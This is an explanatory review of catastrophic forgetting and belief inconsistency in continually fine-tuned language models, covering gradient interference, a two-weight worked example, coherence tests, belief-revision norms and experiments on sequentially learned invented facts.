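# Catastrophic Forgetting and Inconsistent Beliefs in Continually Updated Language Models

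## What is catastrophic forgetting, and why does it happen?

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of performance on earlier material after a neural network trains on new material. Developers of language models, which are neural networks, run into this problem when they train a finished model further. In one experiment in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), ordinary training on medical exam questions lowered the score of Qwen3, an open-weight language model, on grade-school maths problems by 32.5 percentage points. The score fell even though nothing in the medical questions contradicted the arithmetic.

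Lost answers are only part of the trouble. A model that goes through update after update can also keep an outdated fact beside the new one, or learn a new fact and leave unchanged the beliefs that rested on the old one. ("Belief" has a modest working sense here: a claim that the model asserts, or assigns high probability, across differently worded questions.)

Most deployed models do not yet update their weights continually. Google Research's October 2026 post *The sleep framework* describes them as "largely static" after release, with a fixed knowledge cutoff. Search Engine Journal's response, *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, treats Google's own method for moving new information into the weights as research that has not shipped. There are exceptions. For example, Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on user interactions and releases a new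 version as often as every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

### How a language model learns

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

The loss is a single number that measures how far the output is from the wanted output. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is near zero when that probability is close to 1 and grows as the probability falls. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A gradient step moves all the weights a short way in the opposite direction, and the step size,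 or learning rate, sets how far. Training consists of many such steps.

*Teaching AI to learn*, an article for general readers in Transformer, describes a model's knowledge as a snapshot of its current weights. This is a fair description as long as it isn't taken to mean that each fact has its own weight. Each answer depends on many weights that also affect many other answers, so a training step that improves one answer will usually change others, a side effect called interference.

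Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous body of general text, which produces the pretrained weights. Fine-tuning continues the training from those weights on a smaller, chosen dataset. Sequential fine-tuning repeats this with one dataset or fact after another, each round starting from the weights the last one produced. Later rounds often don't use the old data, sometimes because it isn't available. Kumar (2025) notes in *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models* that developers tend not to release their pretraining data, so anyone else who updates the model has to work without it.

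LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a popular and inexpensive form of fine-tuning. It freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small addition to each chosen one, built as the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights, while an addition of rank 8 needs only 65,536, less than half a percent as many. The evidence on whether LoRA reduces forgetting is mixed. Kumar treats it as established that it does, as one might expect from so small a change. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) took a model with 205 million weights, pretrained on educational web text, and fine-tuned it on mathematical text. LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and also forgot more. The two papers used different models and fine-tuning material, so neither result refutes the other. But freezing the original matrices does not guarantee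 less forgetting, because the model applies the addition to every input, old or new.

Distillation trains a model, called the student, to match the output probabilities of a teacher, which can be another model or the same model given extra context. These probabilities carry more information than the correct answer alone. If the teacher gives "mat" a 60% chance of being the next word and "floor" 15%, the student learns both figures. The teacher can also be a frozen copy of the model from before an update, in which case distillation limits how much the update changes the model.

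### The first experiments

Psychologists found the problem while testing neural networks as models of human memory. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen (1989) trained a small network on the 17 single-digit addition problems that contain a one until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on 17 problems that contain a two. After one pass through the twos, the network could no longer answer the ones. During the first passes, it got much worse even at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

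Their other experiment imitated a 1959 study in which people learned one list of responses to a set of cues and then a different list of responses to the same cues. After the same amount of practice on the second list, people still remembered about half of the first list, while the network retained almost none of it. Yet the network learned both lists easily when it was trained on them together. McCloskey and Cohen tried adding hidden units (the network's internal nodes), changing the learning rate, training longer on the first list and freezing some of the weights, but none of these changes solved the problem satisfactorily.

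Roger Ratcliff (1990) found much the same in networks built for recognition memory. One trial with new material seriously damaged memory of well-learned items, and adding hidden units did not help. He also found that the networks became worse at telling studied items from unseen ones as they learned more, whereas people become better at it.

Researchers came to describe these results as a trade-off between stability, the ability to keep what one has learned, and plasticity, the ability to learn more. A lookup table is perfectly stable because adding a row doesn't change the old ones, but it can't answer questions that aren't in it. A network can answer such questions because it processes similar inputs with the same weights, but sharing weights also means that new training can change its old answers.

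### How a step for new material changes the old loss

A short derivation makes the mechanism exact. Let w stand for all the weights, g_old for the gradient of the loss on the old material and g_new for the gradient of the loss on the new. A step of size η (the Greek letter eta) on the new material alone changes the weights to

w − η g_new.

For any small change d in the weights, the old loss changes by approximately g_old · d. The dot is the inner product: multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results. Putting −η g_new in the place of d gives

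change in old loss ≈ −η (g_old · g_new).

The sign of the inner product of the two gradients determines whether training on the new material raises or lowers the old loss. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, the product is positive and the old loss falls. If they are perpendicular, the old loss doesn't change, to a first approximation. If they point in opposed directions, the product is negative and the old loss rises. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) connects this account to earlier work by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) and by Riemer and colleagues (2019), and adds that the damage over a whole training run follows the average of the inner product. A few steps that raise the old loss need not matter much if later steps lower it.

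Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, derive the same formula and test it on five Qwen and LLaMA models with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights. They asked each model benchmark questions, trained it on the ones it got wrong, and checked whether it still answered the others correctly. Plain fine-tuning could leave a model with fewer correct answers overall. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the 7-billion-weight Qwen model gained 127 correct answers and lost 193.

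The models mostly forgot the questions that the formula predicts they would. Yang and colleagues took the old questions whose gradients opposed the new material and compared the third with the most negative inner products to the third with the least negative. The same Qwen model lost 36.0% of its MMLU answers in the strongly opposed group and 0.9% in the weakly opposed group. Losses were higher in the strongly opposed group for all twenty pairings of model and benchmark, though for one LLaMA model on medical questions the difference was only 12.6% against 11.1%. Part of the effect may arise because the model only just gets some questions right. Such questions tend to have large gradients, which make their inner products more negative and their answers easier to flip.

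Intervening in training is a better test. The inner product is a sum with one term per weight, and Yang and colleagues found that typically 50% to 75% of the weights contribute negative terms. When they froze those weights at each update and trained only the others, the Qwen model learned 189 new MMLU answers and lost none. This is good evidence that opposed gradients cause the forgetting, but weaker evidence of a cure, because the procedure needs the old questions to identify which weights to freeze, and forgetting was measured on those same questions.

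### A worked example with two weights

The smallest model that can forget in this way has two weights, which start at w = (0.5, 0.5). It takes an input x of two numbers and outputs w·x, the inner product of the weights and the input.

- Old fact A has input (1, 1) and target 1. The model answers 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is right.
- New fact B has input (1, 0) and target 0. The model answers 0.5, which is wrong.
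- Question C has input (2, 1), the sum of the inputs of A and B. Its right answer is therefore 1 + 0 = 1.

For example, let A be the number of ferries at a town's north pier, B the number at its south pier, and C the total.

We now train on B alone, with a learning rate η of 0.2 and half the squared error as the loss, so the gradient is the error times the input. The error on B is 0.5 and its input is (1, 0), so the gradient is (0.5, 0) and the step lowers the first weight from 0.5 to 0.4. The second weight never changes, because the second component of B's input is zero.

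| Stage | Weights | Answer to A | Answer to B | Answer to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on B | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| After 1 step | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| After 2 steps | (0.32, 0.5) | 0.82 | 0.32 | 1.14 |
| After 3 steps | (0.256, 0.5) | 0.756 | 0.256 | 1.012 |
| End of training on B | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weights that fit everything | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

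Training ends at w = (0, 0.5). The model has learned B perfectly, and its answer to A has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

At the first step, the formula predicts no rise in the loss on A, because the model starts with A exactly right and the loss is at its minimum, where the gradient is zero. The loss still rises from 0 to 0.005 because of a term in η squared, which the approximation drops. From the second step on, the formula does predict a rise. The gradient for A is now (−0.1, −0.1) and the gradient for B is (0.4, 0), so their inner product is −0.04. The predicted rise is 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008 and the true rise is 0.0112, with the squared term again making up the difference. Language models seldom start from exactly zero loss, even on questions they answer correctly, so for them the first-order term can raise the loss from the first step.

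Each step of training on B changes the answer to A by exactly −η × (error on B) × (input of A · input of B). At the first step, this change is −0.2 × 0.5 × 1 = −0.1. Training on B damages the answer to A because their inputs overlap. If B's input had been (1, −1), which is perpendicular to A's input (1, 1), training on B would not have changed the answer to A.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, find the same pattern in a less trivial model, a small network that maps a key (the subject of a fact) to a value (the answer). A gradient step on a new fact shifts the network's internal representation of each old fact in proportion to the overlap between the old and new facts' keys. If all the keys share a component and the errors on the new facts point in the same direction, the representations of all the old facts shift in the same direction too. Such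 a shift may erase the old facts or only make them harder to reach.

### Order of training and lack of room

In the two-weight example, the weights (0, 1) fit A, B and C, and gradient descent on A and B together would reach them, so the model can store both facts. It forgets A because it trains on A first and then on B, when the loss no longer includes the error on A. McCloskey and Cohen's network likewise learned two lists together but not in succession.

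Marek and colleagues trained a small language model with 2 million weights in turn on adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and adding modulo 1,000. Its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed as it learned the next. An identical model kept all four skills when its training also included examples of the earlier tasks, so the model had enough capacity for all four.

Smaller steps do not prevent the model from forgetting A, because training on B ends at (0, 0.5) for any step size at which it converges. Forgetting is easier to limit in larger networks, because many settings of their weights fit the new data and some are closer to the old settings. Marek and colleagues found that low learning rates reduced forgetting when they moved small models from English text to Spanish. However, the returns diminished, and the number of steps grew in inverse proportion to the learning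 rate.

However, a model can run out of room. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model of 6 million weights on 17,000 tokens per weight, far beyond the customary 20 or so, and then fine-tuned it on Spanish with a penalty for changing its predictions on text it had generated itself. This model could improve its Spanish only by losing some of its English, while a model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight improved its Spanish without that loss. They therefore object to the old idea of a trade-off between stability and plasticity. They argue that the two conflict when the model is nearly full or when the training objective contains nothing that protects the old material, but need not conflict otherwise. Their largest model has only about a billion weights, but the results are hard to reconcile with the claim in Transformer that forgetting is as inevitable in modern language models as it was in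 the toy networks of 35 years ago. Developers do train some small commercial-style models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, and lack of room could well be a problem for those.

Size also seems to help because two unrelated directions in a space with very many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the gradients of unrelated tasks should mostly not interfere with each other. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) reports the cosine similarity between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction that serves a rare task mixed into training (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular). It was 0.10, give or take 0.09, in a model with 20 million weights and practically zero in a model with a billion. These figures cover one artificial task and a selected set of neurons, and they concern unrelated material. The Qwen model that lost 193 exam answers had 7 billion weights, but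 it was learning questions from the same exam on which it forgot, where the gradients overlap far more and can conflict.

### Wrong answers that still add up

After training on B, the two-weight model answers 0.5 to A (ferries at the north pier), 0 to B (ferries at the south pier) and 0.5 to C (ferries in total). The answer to C is wrong, but it equals the sum of the other two, so the three answers are consistent with one another. The same is true of every row in the table, including the first, where the answers are 1, 0.5 and 1.5.

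A model can also give a correct answer that is inconsistent with its other answers. After three steps, the answer to C is 1.012, which is almost correct, while A and B are each wrong by about a quarter. Someone who tested the model only on C would stop training there and think it had succeeded.

The two-weight model is consistent because it is linear. For any weights, w·(x_A + x_B) equals w·x_A + w·x_B, so no update can make its answer to C differ from the sum of its answers to A and B. A deep network lacks this guarantee because it applies functions between its layers that do not preserve sums. For example, a unit that subtracts 1 from its input and replaces negative results with zero turns 1 into 0 and 2 into 1. Its outputs for two inputs of 1 add up to 0, but its output for their sum is 1. A network of many such units can learn to add correctly on the questions it trains on. A later update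 to A or B may preserve that agreement, or it may change the answer to A and leave the answer to C unchanged.

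## When is an updated model consistent, and why can accuracy miss it?

A model is consistent if its answers can all be true together and its probabilities obey the rules of probability. Suppose a company moves its head office from Paris to London, and a developer trains a model on the news. If the model now answers that the head office is in London but still answers that it is in France, at least one answer must be wrong, and we can tell this without knowing anything about the company. Accuracy is measured by checking each answer separately against an answer key, so it would show one right answer and one wrong answer, but not that the two contradict each other.

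Consistency can fail between a claim and its negation, between facts that depend on each other, between two wordings or uses of the same fact, and between versions of the model before and after an update.

### A claim and its negation

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, not to claims, so a test of its beliefs needs a way to get from one to the other. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and computing

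credence in p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

Credence is the philosophical term for strength of belief. A model's credence here is P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)), where P(yes) is the total probability of all affirmative answers, including "yeah" and "indeed", and P(no) is the total probability of all negative answers. If a model gives 60% to yes, 20% to no and 20% to evasive answers, its credence is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

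The negation of p is a separate question with its own credence. Nothing in the formula forces the two to fit together, so the rule

p(A) + p(not A) = 1

is a real test that a model can fail. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports such a failure in Qwen3.8-27B, a language model that had to judge whether various labels applied. For the label "entailment", the model gave an average probability of 0.11 to the claim that the label applied and 0.42 to the claim that it did not. These add up to 0.53.

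Such a gap makes the probabilities less accurate than they could be, whatever the truth is. Hofweber and colleagues cite a proof of this by the philosopher James Joyce (1998). Inaccuracy here is the sum of the squared differences between each probability and the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. If we treat 0.11 and 0.42 as a single pair of answers, they score 0.97 if the label applies and 0.35 if it does not. The pair 0.345 and 0.655, which adds up to 1, has lower scores in both cases, 0.86 and 0.24. Joyce showed that for any set of probabilities that breaks the rules of probability, there is a set that follows them and is more accurate in every case.

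### Facts that depend on each other

Many facts make others more or less likely without settling them. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, give the example of a newly discovered species: learning that it is a vertebrate should change one's estimate of whether it is venomous. The law of total probability states how the estimates must fit together:

P(venomous) = P(vertebrate) × P(venomous if vertebrate) + P(invertebrate) × P(venomous if invertebrate).

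Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that the species is a vertebrate, a 10% chance that it is venomous if it is a vertebrate, and a 30% chance that it is venomous if it is not. Its probability for "venomous" should then be 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 18%. If an update makes the model certain that the species is a vertebrate, and the two conditional probabilities stay the same, the probability for "venomous" should fall to 10%. If it stays at 18%, the model has a problem with propagation, which means updating the beliefs that depend on a fact when that fact changes.

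*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) applied this law to seven current models. Each model read a short set of records, such as an inspection log for a faulty machine, and gave each probability in a separate conversation so that no answer could influence another. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the values implied by its other answers by an average of 1.5 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's differed by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro were substantially inconsistent on some questions, no matter how Potash worded them.

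Rewording the questions separates two problems that look alike in a single test. Gemini and another model, GLM 5.3, had the same average gap. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of the problem. Gemini's gaps scattered around values other than zero, so asking again would not help.

A large gap is also a sign that an answer may be inaccurate. Within each model, answers with large gaps were 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as answers with small ones. Potash points out that this is partly inevitable, because two different estimates of one quantity cannot both be right. The samples are also small; only two of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers had large gaps. Still, a developer can compute the gap without knowing the correct answer, which is useful when the answer to a dependent question is hard to establish.

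Qwen3.8-27B failed the simpler test that probabilities add up to 1, but Potash's models nearly always passed it. The two results are compatible because Potash asked the models to state a number, usually after some reasoning, while the Qwen figures come from the probabilities of the first token. Hase and colleagues warn about this difference. A model can express 80% confidence that Beyoncé's latest album is *Cowboy Carter* by giving that answer a probability of 80%, or by always giving it and adding "I am 80% sure". An update may change one kind of confidence and not the other, so comparisons of a model before and after an update should measure the same kind both times.

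### The same fact in other words and other tasks

A model that has learned a fact should answer correctly however the question is worded. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) measures this with robust accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers all its paraphrases correctly. Robust accuracy can be much lower than average accuracy. Suppose a model answers each of eight paraphrases correctly 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all eight right only 43% of the time. If it always gets either all eight right or all eight wrong, its robust accuracy is 90%. Average accuracy is 90% in both cases, so it doesn't show which model is consistent.

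A model can also show knowledge in one task but not in another. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) studied small language models fine-tuned to carry out instructions in ALFWorld, a simulated household. When asked to match a paraphrased description to the right object label, the models with 7 billion weights were right nearly 80% of the time, compared with 1.2% for guessing. When task instructions used the same paraphrases, the models typically completed fewer than 20% of the tasks. Fine-tuning had barely changed their matching scores, so anyone relying on that test would have missed the problem. Some of the gap may reflect the difficulty of acting in several steps, but the models did well when the tasks used their original wording.

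Cross-domain consistency is the broader property: answers to related questions should fit together across subjects, tasks, languages and formats.

### Rules for revising beliefs

All these tests assess a model at a single moment. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish the norms behind them from norms for revision, which govern how beliefs should change over time. A model can satisfy the first set of norms and badly violate the second. For example, if it responded to the news about the head office by changing the company's city to Tokyo and its country to Japan, its answers would be fully consistent with each other, but it would have revised its beliefs badly.

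The classical theory of belief revision is AGM, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. It represents beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything that follows logically from them. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) describes revision in two steps, known as the Levi identity. The first step removes whatever would conflict with the new belief, and the second adds the new belief and its consequences. For example, to accept that the head office is in London, one first gives up the belief that it is not in London. That belief follows from "It is in Paris" and "a company has only one head office" together, so at least one of these has to go too, but logic does not determine which. Hase and colleagues report that philosophers have proposed many standards for choosing and agreed on none, though the usual advice is to give up the beliefs that explain least.

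AGM also requires a new belief to lead to the same result however it is stated (Camargo, 2026, *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*). This standard is hard for a language model to meet because it learns from particular sentences.

AGM deals only in full belief. Bayesian revision handles degrees of belief, using the rule

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E),

where H is a hypothesis and E is the new evidence. In the species example, learning that the animal is venomous should lower the probability that it is a vertebrate from 60% to 0.1 × 0.6 / 0.18, or about 33%. Hase and colleagues treat this as the gold standard, and later in their paper they compare an edited model with an exact Bayesian calculation.

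Hofweber and colleagues doubt that Bayesian norms apply to present models at all. They see fine-tuning as something a developer does to a model from outside, without the model weighing any evidence. But they argue that a model trained to be truthful ought to be coherent after the change, however the change came about. This seems right, but it leaves out the developer. A standard for revision can apply to the training procedure, even if it doesn't apply to the model, because the developer usually knows the new evidence and can reasonably ask whether the procedure produced the beliefs that the evidence supports.

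### When forgetting is the right answer

Agreement over time is the hardest of these properties to score, because some answers should change. The usual measure from research on continual learning ignores this. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, define backward transfer for a model that learns T tasks in order as

BWT = (1 / (T − 1)) × Σ (R_T,i − R_i,i), summed over i from 1 to T − 1.

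R_i,i is the accuracy on task i just after the model learned it, and R_T,i is the accuracy on the same task at the end. A negative value means that later training lowered accuracy on earlier tasks. Each task keeps one fixed test set, so the formula assumes that every old answer is still right. This assumption was harmless in Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments, where the networks classified images, because the correct label for an image such as a handwritten 7 doesn't change.

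Facts about the world can change. Suppose a model answers all 100 questions in its first task correctly. Ten of the answers then go out of date, and the second task consists of the news. With two tasks, backward transfer is the final accuracy on the first task minus the original accuracy.

| What the model does | BWT, original answer key | BWT, corrected answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Revises the 10 outdated answers and keeps the other 90 | −0.10 | 0 |
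| Ignores the news and keeps all 100 old answers | 0 | −0.10 |
| Ignores the news and forgets 10 facts that are still true | −0.10 | −0.20 |

The model that learned nothing scores best on the original answer key, while the model that did everything right and the model that did everything wrong get the same score. The forgetting measure listed with backward transfer in *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (2023) has the same flaw, because it subtracts each old task's current score from its best past score.

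An update can therefore fail by changing beliefs that should stay, as in catastrophic forgetting, or by keeping beliefs that should change. The second error leaves stale facts, which are claims that were correct when the model learned them but no longer are. Freezing the whole model prevents the first error but guarantees the second. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that "retention without revision becomes a source of error" and recommends measuring both how long outdated answers persist after a change and the damage to answers that should have stayed the same.

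Jang, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models*, had already built separate tests for facts that should stay, facts that should change and facts that are new. Dates matter to the sorting. The team Cristiano Ronaldo plays for changed in 2021, but the team he played for in 2010 did not, and a good update should change only the former answer. They combine the three scores into one ratio:

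forgotten / (updated + acquired).

If a model loses 6 points on the unchanging facts and gains 4 on the updated facts and 8 on the new ones, the ratio of loss to gains is 6/(4 + 8) = 0.5, and lower is better. This ratio improves on backward transfer, but each of its three numbers is a net change in an average, and none measures whether an updated fact is consistent with its consequences.

### Two scores of 70%

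Suppose an update concerns 100 companies that have each moved to another country. Afterwards, the model gives the new city for 70 of them and the new country for 70, not necessarily the same 70, and otherwise gives the old answer. Its accuracy is 70% on both the facts and their direct consequences, but the city and country could match for as few as 40 of the companies or as many as all 100.

| Arrangement of the errors | Both new | New city, old country | Old city, new country | Both old | Pairs that agree |
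|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fall on the same companies | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 100% |
| Errors are independent | 49 | 21 | 21 | 9 | 58% |
| Errors fall on different companies | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 40% |

At least 40 pairs must have both the new city and the new country, because 30 wrong cities and 30 wrong countries can affect at most 60 pairs. In general, if the two accuracies are a and b, the share of pairs that agree lies between |a + b − 1| and 1 − |a − b|. Higher accuracy narrows this range, so if both accuracies are 95%, at least 90% of pairs agree. But facts usually have more than one consequence. If a fact has ten, and the model is 95% accurate on the fact and on each consequence, all eleven answers could fit together in as few as 45% of cases.

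The model with perfect agreement is not obviously the best of the three, because it is completely out of date on 30 companies. The model with 40% agreement is never completely out of date, but a user who asks it for both a company's city and country will usually get a contradiction. Which model is worse depends on the use, though a contradiction at least gives the user a reason to check.

### Counting answers lost and gained

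Averages also hide what happened to individual answers. If a model loses 10 correct answers and gains 10 others, its accuracy doesn't change. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, object that facts are not interchangeable in this way, since knowing one American president does not make up for forgetting another. They therefore test a model on the same questions before and after training and count the two kinds of change separately:

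- forgetting is the share of all questions that go from right to wrong;
- backward transfer, in their item-level sense, is the share that go from wrong to right.

The change in accuracy is the difference between the two. On multiple-choice tests, some of the changes are only luck. Two models that guess at random on yes-or-no questions will appear to show 25% forgetting, because half of the first model's guesses are right and the second model gets half of those wrong. Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of this effect. With k options, a guesser is right once for every k − 1 times it is wrong, so

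forgetting expected by chance = (share wrong before / (k − 1)) × share wrong after.

For example, a model's accuracy on a four-option test might fall from 80% to 70% because 15% of the questions go from right to wrong and 5% go from wrong to right. Guessing alone would be expected to move (0.2 / 3) × 0.3 = 2% of the questions from right to wrong, so the corrected forgetting score is 13%. The correction assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer guesses evenly among the options, and that its guesses before and after training are independent. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, since models often favour particular wrong answers.

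Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 models before and after training. Instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, caused low to moderate forgetting overall. Forgetting was highest on questions about culture and general knowledge, while many mathematical answers improved. In an overall score, the gains in mathematics would offset the lost knowledge, but the separate counts show both.

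Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, find similar losses between released versions of open-weight models. For example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor Qwen3 named the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu divide the number of lost answers by the number the old version got right, rather than by the total number of questions, so their rates are higher than Harmon and colleagues' would be for the same model. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, each of five updates broke between 10 and 17 of the 43 to 125 solutions that the old version had got right.

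Even these counts miss damage that has not yet changed an answer. A correct answer can lose probability before another answer becomes more likely, and *The Gentle Collapse* (2026) points out that two models with equal accuracy can retain quite different amounts of old knowledge. The counts also need a corrected answer key; otherwise they include proper revisions as losses.

They also do not measure consistency by themselves. In all three rows of the 70% example, the model gained 70 cities and 70 countries and lost nothing, so the totals are identical. The rows differ in which cities and countries were gained together. To see this difference, a developer needs the record for each question, not just the totals, so that each fact can be matched with its consequences.

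### Do models have beliefs to be consistent about?

Hase and colleagues list twelve problems with knowledge editing, which makes a targeted change to a model to replace one stated fact with another. Several of these problems cast doubt on whether a model's beliefs can be judged at all.

What someone should conclude from an observation depends on their background beliefs, as the raven paradox illustrates. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green apple is evidence that all ravens are black. How strong that evidence is depends on how many objects one thinks are still unseen. If every raven so far has been black and the only object left turns out to be a green apple, the apple proves that all ravens are black. If billions of objects are left, the apple is almost no evidence. Two reasonable people can therefore draw different conclusions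 from the same observation, and an evaluator may mark a model's conclusion wrong only because they don't know what else the model believes.

Another difficulty is that a new fact may be compatible with many possible worlds. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could make both American, both Canadian, or both something else, and no answer key can settle which it should choose. Such cases are not rare. Learning that the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, for example, leaves open where the prime minister does live.

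These objections are strong against answer keys but much weaker against tests of consistency. A model should assign Trudeau the same country it assigns Obama, whichever country that is. Potash's test likewise compares a model's probability with the one its other answers imply, so the evaluator doesn't have to know the right value or share the model's assumptions.

A deeper objection is that a language model may have no single set of beliefs. It learned from text by many authors, and it may simulate whichever speaker the context suggests. An update might then change what one simulated speaker believes and leave the others alone. Or the model may be more like a database, which does not itself aim to be truthful, so any contradictions in it are its builders' fault. Hofweber and colleagues accept part of this. A model that has only been pretrained is supposed to reproduce its training text, and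 that text contradicts itself, so they see no reason the model should be coherent. They think the norm applies once developers train a model to be truthful. Hase and colleagues reply that nobody knows how far this training goes in giving a model beliefs of its own.

One can measure whether a model's answers are consistent without settling whether it has beliefs. A user who hears that a company's head office is in London and also in France has received at least one wrong answer, whether the source has beliefs, imitates text or looks up records. Hofweber and colleagues' credence formula likewise uses only the probabilities of a model's responses. Whether the model has beliefs matters more for diagnosing the cause of an inconsistency. Hase and colleagues note that a failure may come from the editing method, from the model's general inability to keep its beliefs consistent, or from faithful imitation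 of inconsistent text. Testing the model both before and after the update helps, because the update can't have caused a contradiction that was already there.

A model can also easily be consistent without being useful. If it assigns a 50% probability to "yes" on every yes-or-no question, it passes the negation test and satisfies the law of total probability, but its answers give users no information. Consistency tests therefore need to be paired with accuracy tests.

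Finally, Hase and colleagues object to pursuing coherence regardless of how much computation it takes. A person who observes something puzzling doesn't put everything else aside to work out all its implications, and a model with other tasks shouldn't either. They also complain that comparisons of editing methods don't hold computation equal, so a method might look better only because it uses more. Computation limits the tests too. A million facts form about 500 billion pairs, and checking every pair would still miss some contradictions. For example, "A is north of B", "B is north of C" and "C is north of A" are compatible two at a time but not all together. Evaluators therefore have to choose which beliefs to check, and after an update the obvious candidates are the consequences of the fact that changed.

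## Are forgotten facts erased or only harder to reach?

When a model stops answering a question correctly, the fact may be gone from its weights, or it may still be stored there but not retrieved by that question. Psychologists make the same distinction for people, who may fail to recall a name but recognise it when they hear it. Accuracy can't separate the two cases, because a wrong answer counts the same in both. The difference matters for consistency because a model that still holds the fact may answer correctly with some wordings of the question and not others, whereas one that has lost it completely will fail with all of them.

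### Twenty facts, one after another

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, on twenty invented facts, one of which is that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained a new LoRA adapter for each fact and merged it into the weights before starting on the next. Most of the facts contradict common knowledge, so the model couldn't easily guess them. Before training, it got only 4% of the questions right.

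They tested each fact with five types of question, none of which appeared in training. Recall and paraphrase questions ask for the fact itself. Application questions ask the model to use it, such as by explaining how to melt a piece of Zorvathine. Composition questions combine it with other knowledge, such as by asking whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, which is far colder than −10 °C. Counterfactual questions ask how the invented fact differs from what we would normally expect.

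Two other language models graded the answers. Strict grading accepts only an answer to the question asked, in this case that the vessel would melt. Lenient grading also accepts an answer that only states that Zorvathine melts in the cold. If the lenient score is much higher than the strict one, the tested model can recite the fact but can't use it.

O'Neill and colleagues compared two kinds of training data. The first repeats one statement of a fact in two fixed formats. The second has 24 varied examples, which reword the fact, ask and answer questions about it, give a consequence, or contrast it with common knowledge. Just after the model learned a fact from repeated statements, its lenient score was 26 to 28 percentage points above its strict score. With varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. Training on the repeated statement for eight times as long did not consistently help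 the model use the fact. Training on 24 different questions that only asked for the fact cut the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4, so variety alone provides much of the benefit, even when no example gives a consequence of the fact.

They then returned to the first nineteen facts after the model had learned the twentieth. These scores leave out the counterfactual questions.

| How the model learned every fact | Strict accuracy on facts 1 to 19 |
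|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 1% |
| Off-policy distillation | 13% |
| On-policy distillation | 27% or 31% |
| Varied examples | 46% |

In the distillation runs, the teacher was the model before the update, and only the teacher had the new fact in its prompt. In off-policy distillation, the teacher generates the practice answers in advance. In on-policy distillation, the student generates them as it learns, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for the student's text. The two on-policy figures come from two ways of weighting the differences between teacher and student. All the distillation runs used the same varied prompts, but none retained as much as direct training on varied examples.

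The gap between repeated and varied training reappeared with a second set of invented facts (2.9% versus 36.8%). But even with the best method, the model lost more than half of the earlier answers after only twenty facts.

### Later facts decide what survives

Training on varied examples could help either by storing a fact more securely or by doing less damage to facts already stored. To separate these explanations, O'Neill and colleagues trained the model on one fact and then on the same ten later facts, choosing the kind of data for each stage independently. They repeated this for 24 starting facts and measured how well the model still answered questions about the first one.

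| | Later facts: repeated statements | Later facts: varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| First fact: repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| First fact: varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Switching the later facts to varied examples raised retention by an average of 37.6 points (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Switching the first fact to varied examples had no clear effect (−2.4 points, interval −9.2 to 4.1). A developer who uses varied examples for one fact but not for the next ten should therefore expect the model to forget the first.

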